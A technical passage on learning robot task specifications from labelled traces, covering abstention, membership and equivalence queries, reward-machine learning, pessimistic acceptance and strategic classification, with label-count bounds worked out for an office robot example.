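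*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the original framework as the case where the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for an abstention. If the penalty for a wrong answer is also finite, a designer can choose k. The last column assumes that one wrong answer is as bad as 100 abstentions.

| Wrong answers allowed | Abstentions, at most | Worst-case cost in abstentions |
|---|---|---|
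| 0 | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| 1 | 4,516 | 4,616 |
| 2 | 516 | 716 |
| 3 | 190 | 490 |
| 4 | 109 | 509 |
| 9 | 46 | 946 |
| 22 (majority vote) | 0 | 2,200 |

The target must lie in the class, and somebody must supply a label each time the learner abstains. A task specification applies to a whole trace, so the robot may already have broken the decoration by the time the trace is complete. Abstaining prevents the damage only if a planner or simulator can predict the trace before the robot moves.

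### Asking about traces on which candidates disagree

Random sampling wastes most labels on traces that all remaining candidates classify the same way. Roy and Huang's learner avoids this by choosing which traces the person labels.

The program starts with ten random traces and lists every formula within the size limit that fits their labels. The smallest becomes the current hypothesis. The program then picks a rival from the list and looks for a trace on which the two disagree. If it finds one, it asks for the trace's label, which must contradict one of the two, and deletes every formula that the label contradicts. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent, and the program discards the rival without asking for a label. It stops when it can no longer separate the hypothesis from any remaining formula.

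To find a separating trace, the program first checks a pool of short traces. If none works, it tracks what the rest of a trace would have to satisfy after each step. Take the target ¬n U (f ∧ F g) and the rival F(f ∧ F g). After the step {n}, the target can no longer hold, but the rival still can. A second step {f, g} satisfies the rival, so {n}, {f, g} is a shortest trace that separates the two. But a robot can't produce this trace, because it can't be at the coffee machine and the office at once. When the program has a model of the building, it also tracks the robot's position and considers only possible moves. In the small room, it would find the eight-step run across the decoration.

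Each question eliminates at least one group of equivalent formulas. If the class contains N distinct rules, the learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample. In an environment, two rules are distinct only if they differ on some feasible trace. If one in a hundred of the 5.1 million formulas expresses a distinct rule, the limit is about 51,000 questions.

The experiments needed far fewer labels. On arbitrary traces, the learner used 16.2 labels on average, including the first ten, and never more than 32. In the environments, it used 12.5 on average and at most 21. These figures are for the simplest order of rivals, in which the smallest come first. Every run in the environments found the target, as did every run on arbitrary traces with this order and three others. Choosing questions that divide the candidates as evenly as possible saved only half a label on arbitrary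 traces.

A formula that is equivalent to the target in a given environment is safe to optimize there, provided the search for traces that separate the two was complete. Roy and Huang's program stopped searching after 30 actions, but this happened not to affect any final result.

The learner needs labels on demand, correct answers and a target in the class. The main experiments met all three conditions, partly because the size limit was always one node above the target's size. Wrong hints can exclude the target from the class. When the learner used them to narrow the search, it found the target in only 58 to 74 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces and in 43 of 80 runs in the environments, though every formula it returned still fitted all the labels.

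### Equivalence queries

Roy and Huang's learner uses only membership queries, each of which asks for the label of a single trace. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared these with equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a whole specification. The teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a trace that the specification misclassifies.

Mistake bounds and equivalence-query bounds are nearly interchangeable. Littlestone shows that a learner that makes at most M mistakes can identify the target with at most M + 1 equivalence queries, because every counterexample is a mistake. The majority vote therefore needs at most 23 queries for the 5.1 million formulas. If the learner may propose only members of the class, it may need |H| − 1 queries, as when each rule accepts a single trace. Membership queries do no better on that class, since each "no" rules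 out only one rule.

Neither equivalence queries nor membership queries alone are enough to learn automata efficiently. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that no learner can always identify an automaton with a polynomial number of equivalence queries about automata of polynomial size. Membership queries fail because a small automaton can accept just one string, which the learner would have to guess. Angluin's earlier L* algorithm uses both kinds and needs only a polynomial number of queries.

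Zhou describes a result by Chase and Freitag that explains how the combination helps. Suppose the learner wants to propose the prediction rule of Littlestone's optimal algorithm, but no n-state automaton expresses it. Then there is a small set of traces on which every n-state automaton disagrees with the rule at least once. The learner asks for the labels of these traces. Because the target is an n-state automaton, at least one label contradicts the rule, so the learner finds a mistake without proposing anything outside the class.

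A counting argument that Zhou uses for a more general kind of automaton shows that n(n + 1) traces are enough for such a proof. For four states and three propositions, this means 20 membership queries for each of at most 68 mistakes, plus a final equivalence query, for a total of at most 1,361 queries. The Occam bound for the same class was 1,003 random traces, but it allowed an error of 5%. The result limits only the number of queries, and choosing them may take a very long computation.

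Few people can tell whether a formula or automaton expresses exactly what they want. Angluin suggests testing the proposed specification on random examples instead of asking a person to judge it, and treating the first disagreement as the counterexample. If the source of examples is fixed, the result is again an ordinary PAC guarantee. A policy trained on the proposed specification is a more useful source, because its traces are the ones that matter.

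### Counterexamples from policy training

Xu and colleagues use policy training in this way. Whenever an episode's true reward contradicts the current machine, their program switches to a smallest machine consistent with the stored episodes. In their convergence proof, the program never returns to an old machine, because a stored episode contradicts it. The true machine fits every episode, so a smallest consistent machine is never larger than the true one. Only finitely many machines are that small, so the program must eventually stop switching. Its last machine is almost surely right about every sequence of events that can happen in the environment, because the training algorithm takes a random action with some fixed probability at every step and would otherwise eventually produce a contradicting episode, forcing another switch.

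Choosing the smallest machine prevents the program from moving to larger and larger machines forever, a purpose it does not serve in the Occam bound.

The proof requires long episodes. For a building with 108 cells and a four-state machine, the formula in the paper gives about 3 × 10^33 steps. A more direct argument reduces this to 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728, the number of combinations of the robot's cell, the true machine's state and the learned machine's state, because a shortest route to a disagreement never visits the same combination twice. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments, and the policies became optimal within 150,000 training steps. Those experiments used a faster learner that does not always return a smallest machine, so the proof does not cover them.

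Learning can converge despite sensor errors. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) let the agent estimate which propositions hold in each location and update the estimates from noisy readings. They prove convergence if the rewards are correct, the episodes are long enough, and the estimates are eventually right with probability above one half.

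Neither result limits the number of failures during learning. There are 2^96 ways to build a four-state machine with rewards of 0 or 1 over three propositions, and in principle each correction might rule out only one of them. A majority vote over the same machines would make at most 96 mistakes. Extra failures do little harm in a simulator, but a robot in a real building has to break a decoration before it can learn that breaking it was wrong.

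Combining the vote with Angluin's random tests limits the number of labels. In each round, a training algorithm optimizes a policy against the current vote over the 5.1 million formulas. A person then labels up to 123 fresh traces from that policy. If a label contradicts the vote, the learner deletes the formulas that were wrong and starts the next round. If no label contradicts it, the process stops.

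The vote makes at most 22 mistakes, so there are at most 23 rounds. If the vote misclassifies more than 5% of a policy's traces, the probability that all 123 tests fail to detect this is below 0.05/23. With probability at least 95%, the process therefore ends with a policy on which the vote's error is at most 5%, after at most 23 × 123 = 2,829 labels. In a deterministic building, a deterministic policy always produces the same trace, so one label per round is enough, and the process needs at most 23 labels in total.

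Testing the trained policy takes far fewer labels than covering every policy in advance, but the guarantee applies only to that policy, and further training requires new tests. The vote must also accept at least one run the robot can make. A learner that must return a single small formula can use the same procedure and assign round k a share δ/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted failure probability. The tenth round then takes 154 tests, but the number of rounds is no longer limited to 23.

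### Accepting only what every candidate accepts

A pessimistic learner accepts a trace only if every candidate that fits the labels accepts it. If the target is in the class and all labels are correct, the target is one of those candidates, so the learner never accepts a trace that the target rejects. This holds for every policy and any number of labels, including zero.

The candidates that remain after the office robot's first four labelled traces include the target, the rival F(f ∧ F g), and X(f ∧ F g), which requires coffee at exactly the second step. In the small room, the target rejects the shortcut across the decoration, and X(f ∧ F g) rejects the detour because the robot reaches the coffee machine only at the fourth step. A pessimistic learner therefore rejects both routes, which leaves the policy with no acceptable route.

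Now the person labels the detour as acceptable. Every remaining candidate accepts that trace, so the policy can follow it. The target is still among the candidates and rejects the shortcut, so the trained robot avoids the decoration. This happens even though nobody has labelled a run with a broken decoration and the rival still fits every label.

A program can apply this rule without listing millions of candidates. To check a trace, it adds the trace to the sample with the label "reject" and searches for a formula within the size limit that fits all the labels. If no such formula exists, every candidate accepts the trace. Each check takes one run of the usual search for a consistent formula.

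Pessimism causes false rejects. An example is the earlier class of "accept everything" and a million rules that each reject a single trace, with all traces equally likely. If the target is "accept everything", any consistent candidate errs on at most one trace in a million after 369 labels, but the pessimistic learner still rejects every trace it has not seen, which is more than 99.9% of them. A low error for each candidate therefore doesn't imply that the candidates agree on most traces. In such a class, the policy can only repeat runs that a person has already approved. Pessimism causes fewer false rejects for the rule about distance from people, because the learner accepts any run that stays at least as far away as the closest approach in an approved run.

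Pessimism also depends heavily on an adequate vocabulary and correct labels. If the vocabulary has no proposition for broken decorations, a careful run and a careless one can have the same trace, so approving the first also approves the second. One wrong label can eliminate the target, which may be the only candidate that would have prevented a false accept.

### Strategic classification

In strategic classification, people adapt to the rule used to classify them. For example, when a bank publishes its loan criteria, applicants change what they can to meet them. The distribution of applications therefore depends on the rule, much as the distribution of traces depends on the specification.

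A PAC guarantee is still possible if the applicants themselves come from a fixed distribution and the bank knows how they respond. Let r_h(x) be what applicant x submits under rule h, and let t(x) say whether x would in fact repay. The error of h is then

Pr_{x ~ D}[h(r_h(x)) ≠ t(x)]

For each rule, the error after applicants respond is the probability of a fixed event, so the finite-class proof works as before. If some rule among 5.1 million makes no errors after applicants respond, 369 random applicants with known outcomes are enough to find a rule with an error of at most 5%.

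For a robot, x would be a building and r_h(x) the trace of a policy trained there to satisfy h. The correct label now depends on the trace, and each specification may lead to a different trace, so a single set of labels can't test all candidates. Somebody would have to train a policy for each candidate in each building and label the resulting traces.

The majority-vote procedure avoids training a policy for every candidate. If each test uses a new, randomly chosen building and a policy trained there against the current vote, the same 2,829 labels limit the error in further buildings from the same source. This guarantee again assumes a fixed distribution, but over buildings instead of traces, and it can require 2,829 separate training runs.
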